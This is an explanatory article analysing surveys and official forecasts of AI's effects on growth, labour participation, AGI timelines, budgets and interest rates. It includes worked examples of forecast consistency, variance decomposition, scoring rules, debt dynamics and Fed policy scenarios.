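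Respondents first considered the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. They imagined a panel of experts choosing the scenario that best matched the world at the end of that year, and estimated the probability that each would be the panel's most common choice.

| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
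| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

AI experts and economists gave similar forecasts, with AI experts only two points higher on the rapid scenario. Forecasts varied far more within each group. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

Everyone then forecast growth, productivity, participation and other measures for 2030 and 2050. For each measure, they gave an unconditional forecast and a forecast conditional on each scenario. For some measures they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, meaning they thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below the first value and a 10% chance of exceeding the second.

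### Fast AI progress, ordinary growth

Economists expect AI to advance a lot by 2030 and the economy to carry on much as before. The table gives the median economist's forecasts. Growth rates are annual averages over the five years ending on the stated date.

| Measure | Recent value | Year | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2030 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
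| | | 2050 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.9% | 2030 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| | | 2050 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| | | 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

The median economist expects TFP growth of 1.2% a year by 2030, up from about 1.0%. This 0.2-point rise is close to Arnon's projection for AI in 2030 and about three times Acemoglu's estimate. In the rapid scenario, TFP growth reaches 2.0% by 2030 and 2.5% by 2050.

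The unconditional growth forecast of 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight range from 1.9% to 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. Most of these forecasts are therefore close to the 2.0% growth that economists expect if AI progress is slow.

Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median forecast comes near the 30% economic growth that some AI forecasters discuss. AI experts have the highest medians, at 3.7% for 2030 and 5.3% for 2050. But a quarter of AI experts expect growth of 10% or more by 2050 in this scenario, and a quarter of superforecasters expect labor force participation to have fallen to 36% or lower by then.

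When economists explained why they expected capable AI to add so little to growth, they most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, citing electrification and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey itself may also have pulled the forecasts towards the historical trend by displaying past data prominently beside each question.

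The width of the published ranges depends on how the researchers combine the answers. Taking the median economist's 10th and 90th percentiles gives growth of 1.2% to 5.5% for the rapid scenario in 2030, which shows how unsure a typical economist is. Pooling every economist's full range into one distribution also captures their disagreement and widens the range to 1.2% to 6.4%. For participation in 2050, the pooled distribution for the rapid scenario gives about a 14% chance of a rate below 45%. A ministry preparing for bad outcomes should use the pooled version, because an economist whose forecast is far from the median may be right.

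### Checking the participation forecasts

If one person's forecasts are consistent, the unconditional forecast is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the probability of each scenario. Applying this rule to economists' participation forecasts for 2050 gives

$$0.386 \times 59.2 + 0.474 \times 57.0 + 0.140 \times 55.0 \approx 57.6$$

The economists' stated unconditional forecast is 58.3%. They haven't necessarily contradicted themselves, because the rule applies to the mean of one person's distribution, while the published figures are medians across many people. An example with three hypothetical economists, each of them consistent, shows how a gap can arise between the stated forecast and the one the rule implies.

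| | Chance of rapid AI | Participation if slow | Participation if rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | 50% | 62% | 60% | 61.0% |
| Economist B | 10% | 60% | 50% | 59.0% |
| Economist C | 30% | 56% | 40% | 51.2% |
| Published summary | 30% (mean) | 60% (median) | 50% (median) | 59.0% (median) |

The weighted average of the published medians is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57%, two points below the published unconditional figure. All three medians are Economist B's forecasts, but B thinks rapid AI is much less likely than the average respondent does. The real gap is smaller, at 0.7 points. For growth in 2030, the weighted figure is 2.47%, close to the stated 2.5%.

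Karger and colleagues also wrote to people whose forecasts looked inconsistent, and dropped anyone whose unconditional forecast still lay outside the range of their conditional ones.

The survey's most quotable result, that rapid AI would cost about 10 million jobs by 2050, deserves a closer look. It comes from the difference between the participation forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios, multiplied by the US adult population:

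$$(0.592 - 0.550) \times 270 \text{ million} \approx 11 \text{ million}$$

The researchers rounded this down to 10 million. The number counts people who would be outside the labour force, so it includes anyone who stops working because their investments have made them rich but leaves out people who lose their jobs and keep looking for work. Economists expect unemployment in 2050 to be 5% in the slow scenario and 6% in the rapid one, which would put the share of adults with a job at 56.2% and 51.7%. The gap is therefore about 4.5 points, or 12 million jobs.

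Economists give this scenario a 14% chance. The unconditional forecast is only 0.9 percentage points, or about 2.4 million people, below the slow-scenario forecast.

AI also explains less of the fall in labour force participation than the headline suggests. According to Karger and colleagues, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares the forecasts US lawmakers use, projects participation of about 62.2% in 2050. Economists expect 59.2% even if AI progress is slow, so about three quarters of the gap between economists and the CBO is not due to faster AI. Economists may be more pessimistic than the CBO about ageing, or they may have extended the downward trend on the chart in front of them.

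### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

Cunningham compared published projections and concluded that forecasters mostly agree about the economics but disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues split the total spread in their survey's forecasts into parts and reached the opposite conclusion.

Imagine picking a scenario at random according to its probability, then picking an economist, then drawing one outcome from that economist's range for that scenario. The outcomes vary for several reasons, and a standard result in statistics separates them. With *Y* for the outcome, *S* for the scenario and *F* for the forecaster,

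$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(Y|S,F)]}_{\text{own uncertainty}} + \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(E[Y|S,F]\,|\,S)]}_{\text{disagreement about effects}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[Y|S])}_{\text{differences between scenarios}}$$

The last term splits again into each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will happen. This disagreement would be large if economists mainly disagreed about AI itself, while the second term would be large if they mainly disagreed about AI's effects on the economy.

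| Share of total variance, economists | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement about effects | Uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

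For growth in 2030, economists' disagreement about the effects of AI is about 50 times as large as their disagreement about which scenario will occur. Both are small compared with the uncertainty each economist reports, which includes recessions, wars and everything else that affects GDP.

The final column could not have been large, though, because economists expect growth in the rapid scenario to be only about a percentage point higher than in the others, while the standard deviation of their pooled forecasts is 1.5 points. The two scenario columns add up to about 5% for growth. With the same average probability and conditional forecasts, the final column could not have passed that 5% even if some economists had been certain of rapid AI and the rest certain it would not happen. The result mostly reflects economists' belief that AI's abilities will matter little for GDP by 2030.

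The method also counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about its economic effects. Economists gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast, so the researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. Suppose two economists agree about AI's effects in every scenario, but one expects slow progress and the other moderate. They will forecast different growth in the merged scenario and appear to disagree about effects. The median conditional forecasts for the two scenarios are 0.6 points apart, and economists' probabilities for the slow scenario vary widely. A rough calculation from those figures suggests the merger accounts for about two of the 16 points, so the main conclusion still holds.

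Karger and colleagues acknowledge that one person who chooses the rapid scenario may imagine AI just past the threshold while another imagines AI far beyond it. The researchers think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress on mental work and slower progress on robots.

Cunningham and the survey team are probably both right about the forecasts they studied. The published projections differ in their assumptions about AI, from Acemoglu's, which holds AI's abilities fixed, to GATE's, which assumes that AI will eventually do everything. Economists who read the same description of AI still disagree about how quickly firms will adopt it, whether new jobs will replace the old ones and how governments will respond.

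Conditional forecasts have a practical advantage here, because a forecaster can keep them and change the probabilities. Economists on a separate panel that answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 already gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, against 10% in the main survey, and AI has improved a great deal since. With probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% for slow, moderate and rapid progress, the economists' conditional forecasts for 2030 give

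$$0.2 \times 2.0 + 0.5 \times 2.6 + 0.3 \times 3.3 \approx 2.7$$

Roughly doubling the chance of rapid AI therefore adds only about 0.2 percentage points to expected growth. Anyone who thinks this increase is too small has to dispute the 3.3% figure.

### When experts expect AGI

Timeline surveys face the same difficulties, and their answers are further apart. The separate panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has questioned AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and superforecasters since 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP members answered questions about AGI in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for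 no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert put an 80% chance on most panel members agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is a conditional forecast, and news coverage can easily leave out the condition. Multiplying the probability attached to that date by the 80% makes the forecast unconditional.

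| Date | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not around 2057, seven years later than the headline date. Karger and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median forecast for AI that outperforms people at all tasks was 2047.

The Metaculus community forecast was about 2033 in early 2026, roughly 25 years earlier than the unconditional LEAP date. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since a system could pass most tests of general ability and still perform worse than a top tax lawyer. The forecasters also differ, since anyone can forecast on Metaculus, while the institute recruits experts based on their publications and jobs.

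Movements in the Metaculus number are hard to interpret because the people forecasting change over time. As *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) points out, this alone can shift the average, even if nobody has changed their mind. LEAP avoids much of this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, it asked 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

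Most of the individual forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* moved their AGI dates later during 2025, but all those who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, reports a further small move towards earlier dates. If forecasters can see that the next piece of news will probably shorten their timelines, they should shorten them now. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a sign that people are adjusting too slowly, although a few months is too short to prove it.

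### Response bias

Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and they differed from the invited group as a whole. Among the economists, 26% of respondents had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of those invited, and 35% worked in North America, compared with 55%. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, much as pollsters do.

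Weighting matters for the longest forecasts, although they describe its effect on the results as minimal. In the rapid scenario, it lowered the median economist's forecast of participation in 2050 from 58.0% to 55.0%, and the growth forecast from 4.0% to 3.5%. The most heavily weighted economist counted about 13 times as much as the least heavily weighted. The 10 million figure therefore depends heavily on a few senior economists and North Americans.

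Weighting can correct only for characteristics the researchers know about. Economists who agree to spend a working day forecasting AI's effects probably find the subject more important than those who ignore the email, and weighting by age or continent does not correct for that difference. The payments also did not obviously reward accuracy, since experts earned $100 an hour and the ten $500 prizes went to the best written explanations.

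### How wording changes the answer

Small changes in a question can change what its answer means. In June 2025, LEAP members estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Their average answers were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. These figures are predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities that each scenario will occur.

When people are asked to predict a panel's opinion, the share they expect to choose a scenario can be mistaken for the probability that the scenario will win the vote. A forecaster who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose slow, 55% moderate and 15% rapid would answer "30%" for the slow scenario while believing it has no chance of winning. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error of this kind, and the institute corrected both the post and the report behind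 it.

Karger's team asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, which solves this problem but leaves others. Respondents still had to predict what experts will say about AI in 2030, including how a panel would judge a mixed picture, such as AI that excels at mathematics while robots remain clumsy. The question also offered only three scenarios, so someone who expected less progress than the slow one describes could not say so.

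Respondents also saw the June 2025 averages before answering. Economists then gave the moderate scenario 47.4%, almost the same as the 47.9% they had been shown. That may be a coincidence, but a future survey could easily test whether the earlier figures influence answers by showing them to only half the respondents.

### Scoring a range with pinball loss

Forecasters who give ranges need a scoring rule that rewards honest ones. Counting how often the outcome lands inside the range doesn't work, because a forecaster could make every range enormous. Pinball loss avoids this by scoring each percentile separately. For a forecast *f* of percentile *q* and an outcome *y*,

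$$L_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y - f) & \text{if } y \ge f \\ (1-q)\,(f - y) & \text{if } y < f \end{cases}$$

A lower score is better. For example, the median economist's forecast for growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario has percentiles of 1.2%, 3.3% and 5.5%, and growth could turn out to be 2.0%.

| Percentile | Forecast | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.2% | 0.1 × (2.0 − 1.2) | 0.08 |
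| 50th | 3.3% | 0.5 × (3.3 − 2.0) | 0.65 |
| 90th | 5.5% | 0.1 × (5.5 − 2.0) | 0.35 |
| Total | | | 1.08 |

The 90th percentile forecast missed by much more than the median but received a smaller penalty, because a forecaster expects the outcome to fall below the 90th percentile nine times in ten. If growth had landed above it, the penalty for each point of error would have been nine times as large.

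This imbalance makes honest reporting the best strategy. If a forecaster raises the 90th percentile slightly, the loss grows by a tenth of the increase when the outcome lands below it and shrinks by nine tenths when the outcome lands above. These effects cancel out on average only if landing below is nine times as likely as landing above, which is what a 90th percentile means.

A loss of 1.08 means little until there is another forecast to compare it with. The economists' unconditional percentiles were 1.0%, 2.5% and 4.0%.

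| Growth turns out to be | Loss, rapid-scenario forecast | Loss, unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| 4.5% | 1.03 | 1.80 |

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. If growth is 2.0% and the 2030 panel judges the scenario to be moderate, the rapid-scenario forecast is neither right nor wrong, and its score of 1.08 should not count. The economists put the chance of the rapid scenario at about one in seven, so their forecasts for it, which matter most for preparing for disruption, will probably never be scored.

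The scenario probabilities can be scored whatever happens. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each probability and what occurred, counting the scenario that happened as 1 and the others as 0. If the panel chooses moderate, the economists score

$$0.386^2 + (1 - 0.474)^2 + 0.140^2 \approx 0.45$$

and the superforecasters score 0.55, so the economists win. If it chooses slow, the economists score 0.62 and the superforecasters 0.50. Someone who gave each scenario a third would score 0.67 in either case.

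### What the first results can tell

The survey's 2030 growth forecasts will be of little use for judging which group forecasts best. The median economist, AI expert and superforecaster all gave 2.5%, so these forecasts will score the same whatever happens. Growth over five years also provides only one result to score, and a single recession could determine it. The labor force participation forecasts are more useful because they differ, with economists expecting 61.0% and superforecasters 62.0%.

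Short-term questions give quicker feedback. Respondents to the same survey forecast unemployment and inflation for March 2026, growth and productivity for the year to the end of 2026, and the revenue of the largest AI company that December. Only the March figures have come out, and the paper appeared too early to score them. The March forecasts would be a weak test of anyone's views on AI even if they were scored, since tariffs or oil prices can easily move inflation more than AI does in six months.

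LEAP provides a better early test. In the spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, on METR's measure. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.0. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The record had risen in 18 days by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert forecast by the end of the year.

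The forecast is for the longest task by the end of the year, so the answer can't be lower than 3.1 hours. The losses on the median forecast show how much still depends on the remaining weeks.

| Longest task at year end | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 hours | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the record stays where it was in May, the public's forecast will be the most accurate, despite being the least informed. Even a clear result would cover only one question, and it takes dozens of questions to distinguish a forecaster's skill from luck.

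Superforecasters have a track record of accurate forecasts. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and later research found that they stayed accurate over several years. However, the questions were mostly geopolitical, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI's effect on employment by 2050. Superforecasters' accuracy is a good reason to trust their forecasts of next year's unemployment rate, but a much weaker reason to prefer their 2050 forecasts to an economist's.

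### Forecasts by language models

Language models could remove several of the survey's problems. Using them avoids the problem of experts declining to take part, and a ministry could ask a model the same question in 50 different wordings to see how much the answer changes. The obstacle is accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports quarterly contests in which AI forecasters competed with human professionals on real events. A negative score means the AI did worse than the professionals.

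| Quarter | AI score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

Professional forecasters won every quarter, although the result for the end of 2024 could be due to chance. They still led individual AI models on the contest's leaderboard in 2026. The quarterly scores stop in mid-2025, several generations of models ago, so they are poor evidence about the best current systems.

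Some researchers have reported that language models already match superforecasters, but they usually tested the models on events that had already happened. A model's training data may have included the outcome, or its search tool may have returned an article written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt such results.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes ForecastBench, which tracks how well models forecast real-world events. One reader objected that it compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters. Individual errors partly cancel out in a median, so the median forecast is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. A fairer test would use the median of several models.

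Companies that sell forecasts have an interest in whether AI will overtake human forecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of a LEAP survey made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI overtaking them than the full report did. The company says superforecasters working with AI will do best.

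A language model asked to forecast jobs in 2030 has probably been trained on the published projections, so its answer may repeat them and add no independent information. A ministry can find out how much a model adds by recording the model's forecasts of unemployment, participation and inflation before each monthly release, alongside those of its own economists. After a year it would have 36 scored forecasts from each, and the model could not have looked up any of the results.

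## Using the forecasts in budgets, interest rates and labour policy

A budget office has to publish a single path for growth and tax revenue, however widely forecasters disagree about AI. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) now include a small, explicit AI effect in their forecasts. Central banks have more freedom because they can prepare for several outcomes and change interest rates when one starts to appear. Labour ministries need to know the timing of the effect more than its size, because a retraining programme that opens two years after the layoffs helps few people.

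### What the budget offices assume

CBO put an AI assumption into its baseline for the first time in February 2026. According to AEI, the assumption adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 2026 and 2036. That would leave output 1% higher in 2036 than without AI (Fortune, 2026) and partly make up for slower population growth. CBO's projection is slightly above Acemoglu's and below Arnon's.

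CBO (2026) describes its projections as the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. For AI's effect on productivity growth, the average is probably higher than the middle, because AI can hardly reduce growth by much but has a small chance of adding a full point or more. A treasury estimating its expected revenue should therefore treat CBO's 0.1-point estimate as a little low, even if CBO has the middle right.

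CBO's AI assumption has little effect on its budget projections. *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, gives the rule of thumb that 0.1 points of productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* projects total deficits of $24.4 trillion for 2027 to 2036, so its AI assumption of 0.1 points changes the total by a little over 1%. Changes in trade policy up to July 2026 added $0.9 trillion, three times as much, according to CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy*.

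The article summarises a critique by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who objects that CBO is counting gains that haven't appeared. Luck attributes the recent pickup in US labour productivity to firms shedding staff they had held on to during the pandemic. The San Francisco Fed's measure of TFP, which adjusts for how hard firms are working their staff and machines, grew only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew 2.5%. Luck also compared industries and found that only pandemic labour hoarding explained which ones had sped up, and that none of six measures of AI use did.

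Luck warns that the government could borrow up to $2.2 trillion more over the decade if this effect fades completely. By the rule of thumb, that much extra borrowing corresponds to annual productivity growth about 0.7 points lower, seven times what CBO attributes to AI. He has a good case that the recent pickup may not last, but most of the risk he describes would exist even if CBO had assumed nothing about AI.

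The British assumption is twice as large and matters more. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, assumes that AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. A year earlier, the OBR had said the boost could reach 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of that period, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025).

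The OBR estimates that productivity growth half a point below forecast would raise borrowing by about £40 billion in 2030–31. Removing the AI boost would cost two fifths of that:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.5} \times £40\text{ billion} = £16\text{ billion}$$

The true figure is smaller, because the boost builds up gradually. But the government's main fiscal rule requires tax revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30, and the OBR expects the government to meet it by only £15 billion. The OBR forecasts a surplus of £22 billion the following year. An assumption of 0.2 points could therefore help decide whether a chancellor has to raise taxes.

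Revisions to past productivity data can also be larger than the assumed effect of AI. The OBR closed its economic forecast on 8 September, seven weeks before publication. During those weeks, the Office for National Statistics revised annual growth in output per hour over 2010 to 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0%, a change three times the size of the AI assumption. The revision came mostly from lower estimates of the hours people worked. Output per worker, which matters more for tax revenue, hardly changed.

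The OBR also looked for effects of AI in individual industries. Output per worker in information and communication grew 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 1.3% in the previous period. But growth also sped up in hotels and restaurants, where AI has probably done little, so the OBR kept its forecast for underlying TFP growth unchanged.

### How growth and interest rates change the debt

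Government debt as a share of GDP changes from one year to the next according to

$$d_{t+1} = d_t \times \frac{1+r}{1+g} + p$$

where *d* is the debt ratio, *r* the average interest rate on the debt, *g* the growth of GDP in current prices and *p* the primary deficit, which is the deficit before interest payments. Interest makes the debt larger, while growth makes the economy that supports it larger.

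The table starts with debt at 100% of GDP and a primary deficit of 2.6%, as CBO (2026) projects for the United States in 2026. The growth and interest rates are round numbers for illustration.

| | Growth | Interest rate | Debt after 1 year | Debt after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.0% | 3.5% | 102.1% | 121% |
| Half a point more growth | 4.5% | 3.5% | 101.6% | 116% |
| Half a point more on both | 4.5% | 4.0% | 102.1% | 121% |

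With debt at 100% of GDP, half a point more growth lowers the debt-to-GDP ratio by about half a point a year, and an equal rise in the interest rate cancels the gain. With debt at 50% of GDP, both effects are half as large. The starting case ends close to CBO's projection, in which debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036.

Actual budgets would do somewhat better than the last row. A government pays the old interest rate on existing bonds until they mature, so higher rates take years to affect the whole debt. Faster growth also reduces the primary deficit. After ten years of an extra half point, the economy would be about 5% larger. If tax revenue grew in step and spending stayed the same in dollars, the primary deficit would be almost 1% of GDP smaller. But spending would rise too, because state pensions and public-sector pay tend to follow wages.

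Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, modelled what a once-in-a-generation productivity boom would do to the federal budget. A conventional boom would cut annual deficits from roughly 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. They identify five ways in which an AI boom could be worse for the budget:

- If AI improves medicine, people live longer and draw pensions and health benefits for more years.
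- Income moves from wages to profits, which the government taxes less. If 5% of GDP moved from wages taxed at 25% to profits taxed at 15%, revenue would fall by 0.5% of GDP.
- People who leave the labour force claim more income support.
- Interest rates rise.
- Competition with other countries over AI raises defence spending.

Together, the five offsets could cancel more than half of the improvement in the deficit. CBO projects a deficit of 6.7% of GDP for 2036, so the deficit would still be above 4% even after a historic boom. Harris and colleagues found that the growth rate matters far more than any other variable, so the offsets are worth refining only after a forecaster has settled on a range for growth.

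Bove (2026) reports the conventional gain as $2.2 trillion off the deficit by 2036. This amount is for a single year, since CBO's figures imply a GDP of about $46 trillion in 2036, and 5% of that is $2.3 trillion. Luck's warning of $2.2 trillion in extra borrowing is a ten-year total, so the two amounts are very different in size even though the figures match.

Economists at the Budget Lab at Yale put survey forecasts of productivity into a simple debt model. In their most optimistic scenario, which combines strong productivity growth with no mass unemployment, debt levels off as a share of the economy, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). If many people lose their jobs and the government supports them, the outlook still improves, but less. In later modelling, the group found that current tax policies would limit the gains, according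 to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

A finance ministry can't tell today which of these combinations will come true. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) therefore considers policies that work under several scenarios. In practice, a ministry could keep a cautious central forecast and publish it alongside the projected deficit under each AI scenario. It should also avoid committing the revenue from a boom before it arrives, because a tax cut is much harder to reverse than to postpone.

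### Why AI can raise inflation first and lower it later

Building data centres raises demand now, while the extra output from using AI comes later. Suppose an economy can produce 100 and its people and firms want to buy 100. Data-centre orders raise demand to 101, and prices go up. If AI later allows the economy to produce 103 while demand has reached only 102, firms compete for customers and inflation falls. The inflationary phase can last longer if AI shares rise and shareholders spend some of their gains straight away.

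Data centres have already pushed up the prices of chips and electronics, but a fall in housing investment has dampened their effect on overall demand. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) puts capital spending by the five largest data-centre investors at $200 billion in 2024 and close to $1 trillion by 2027, against total US private investment of about $5.5 trillion. Yet the fall in housing has kept private investment roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. If lower interest rates revived house building while the AI boom continued, the combined demand would push inflation up again.

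A productivity boom doesn't clearly justify low interest rates even when it arrives. It holds down prices, but it also tends to raise the natural rate of interest, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Firms want to borrow more when investment is more profitable, and households save less when they expect higher incomes. Cristina Arellano, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, expects AI to raise the natural rate in the short and medium run.

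Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, had earlier argued that AI would raise productivity enough to allow lower rates. Lawder and Cowan reported in February that CBO's forecast of 0.1 points a year undercut that argument. According to CNA, Warsh's view has become more nuanced since he took office, because nobody knows when the productivity gains will arrive and the investment they require is raising prices now. CNA adds that the Fed may have to slow the AI boom to control inflation.

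In January 2026, CBO expected the Fed's main rate to fall to 3.4% by the end of the year. By late November the Fed had raised it once and was poised to do so again in December, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Energy prices and tariffs also contributed to the miss, so it is weak evidence about AI's effects, but it shows how quickly the interest-rate part of a debt forecast can become wrong.

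### Three scenarios at the Federal Reserve

Federal Reserve officials have started describing several AI futures instead of predicting one. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, set out three in a speech on 17 February 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*). At a conference in San Francisco on 16 November, Warsh presented three more that Fed staff had prepared (summarised in Omni's Swedish news report, *Feds tre AI-scenarier*). The two sets are similar enough to compare, and the last column of the table adds a judgement about whether cheaper borrowing would help.

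| What AI does | Barr, February | Fed staff, November | Would lower interest rates help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps most workers | Gradual adoption; some early unemployment, then successful retraining and rising real wages | Faster growth with low unemployment | Little need |
| Replaces many workers | A "jobless boom" in which many people become essentially unemployable | Faster growth with rising unemployment | Only partly |
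| Disappoints | Everyone uses AI, but it is no more revolutionary than email; financial stress | Share prices fall, growth slows and unemployment rises | Yes, unless inflation is still high |

Barr thinks the main danger in the disappointing case is to the financial system. AI investment may need $1 trillion of new debt over five years, and lenders would lose money if demand fell short, as happened after companies laid too much fibre-optic cable around 2000. The staff scenario also includes rising unemployment. According to Cato, the economy then recovers, but without the productivity gains.

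The strongest argument for using scenarios is that unemployment rises in two of them for opposite reasons. When a slump in AI investment costs people their jobs, lower interest rates encourage other spending and bring some of those jobs back, but when AI does the work of paralegals, lower rates don't make employers want paralegals again. A single forecast hides this difference. If the three scenarios had unemployment rates of 4%, 8% and 7% and probabilities of 60%, 15% and 25%, the average would be about 5.4%, which matches none of the scenarios and doesn't show policymakers how to respond.

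Cato objects to using these forecasts to set interest rates. Credible estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by about a factor of ten, and its effect on inflation is even less certain, so the Fed could justify almost any interest rate by choosing the right forecast. Cato also points out that earlier in 2026 Fed officials saw no chance of raising rates. It prefers a rule that ties the interest rate to current inflation and unemployment, so that policy responds to a productivity boom only once the boom shows up in the data. Warsh himself said at the conference, "We can't know the future and ought not to pretend otherwise."

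Cato is right that nobody should set today's interest rate by a guess about productivity in 2030, but a rule needs some guesses too. A common version of the Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor, is

$$i = r^* + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) - (u - u^*)$$

where *i* is the interest rate the central bank should set, π is inflation, *u* is unemployment, *r\** is the natural rate after inflation and *u\** is the unemployment rate that remains in a healthy economy. With inflation at 3%, unemployment at 5.5%, *r\** at 1% and *u\** at 4.5%, the rule gives 3.5%. If AI has raised *u\** to 5.5%, because displaced workers take longer to find suitable jobs, the answer is 4.5%. If AI has also raised *r\** by half a point, it is 5%. The published data are the same in all three cases.

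Fed governor Lisa Cook has warned that AI could raise the underlying level of unemployment, CNA reports. A central bank that follows a rule still has to decide whether higher unemployment is temporary, and scenarios help by identifying what to look for. Rising unemployment suggests displacement if company profits and output per hour keep growing, and a bust if investment and share prices fall.

Official statistics may be slow to show AI's economic effects. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, describes how Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman in the 1990s, handled a similar problem. In 1995 and 1996 official data showed no pickup in productivity, and standard models implied that the Fed should raise interest rates to prevent inflation. Greenspan doubted the data because firms were spending so much on computers. He got better evidence from individual businesses, such as retailers that used new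 systems to hold less stock and trucking companies that used GPS to avoid driving empty. The Fed was patient, and strong growth followed without an inflation problem. Later revisions showed that productivity had started to accelerate before 1995.

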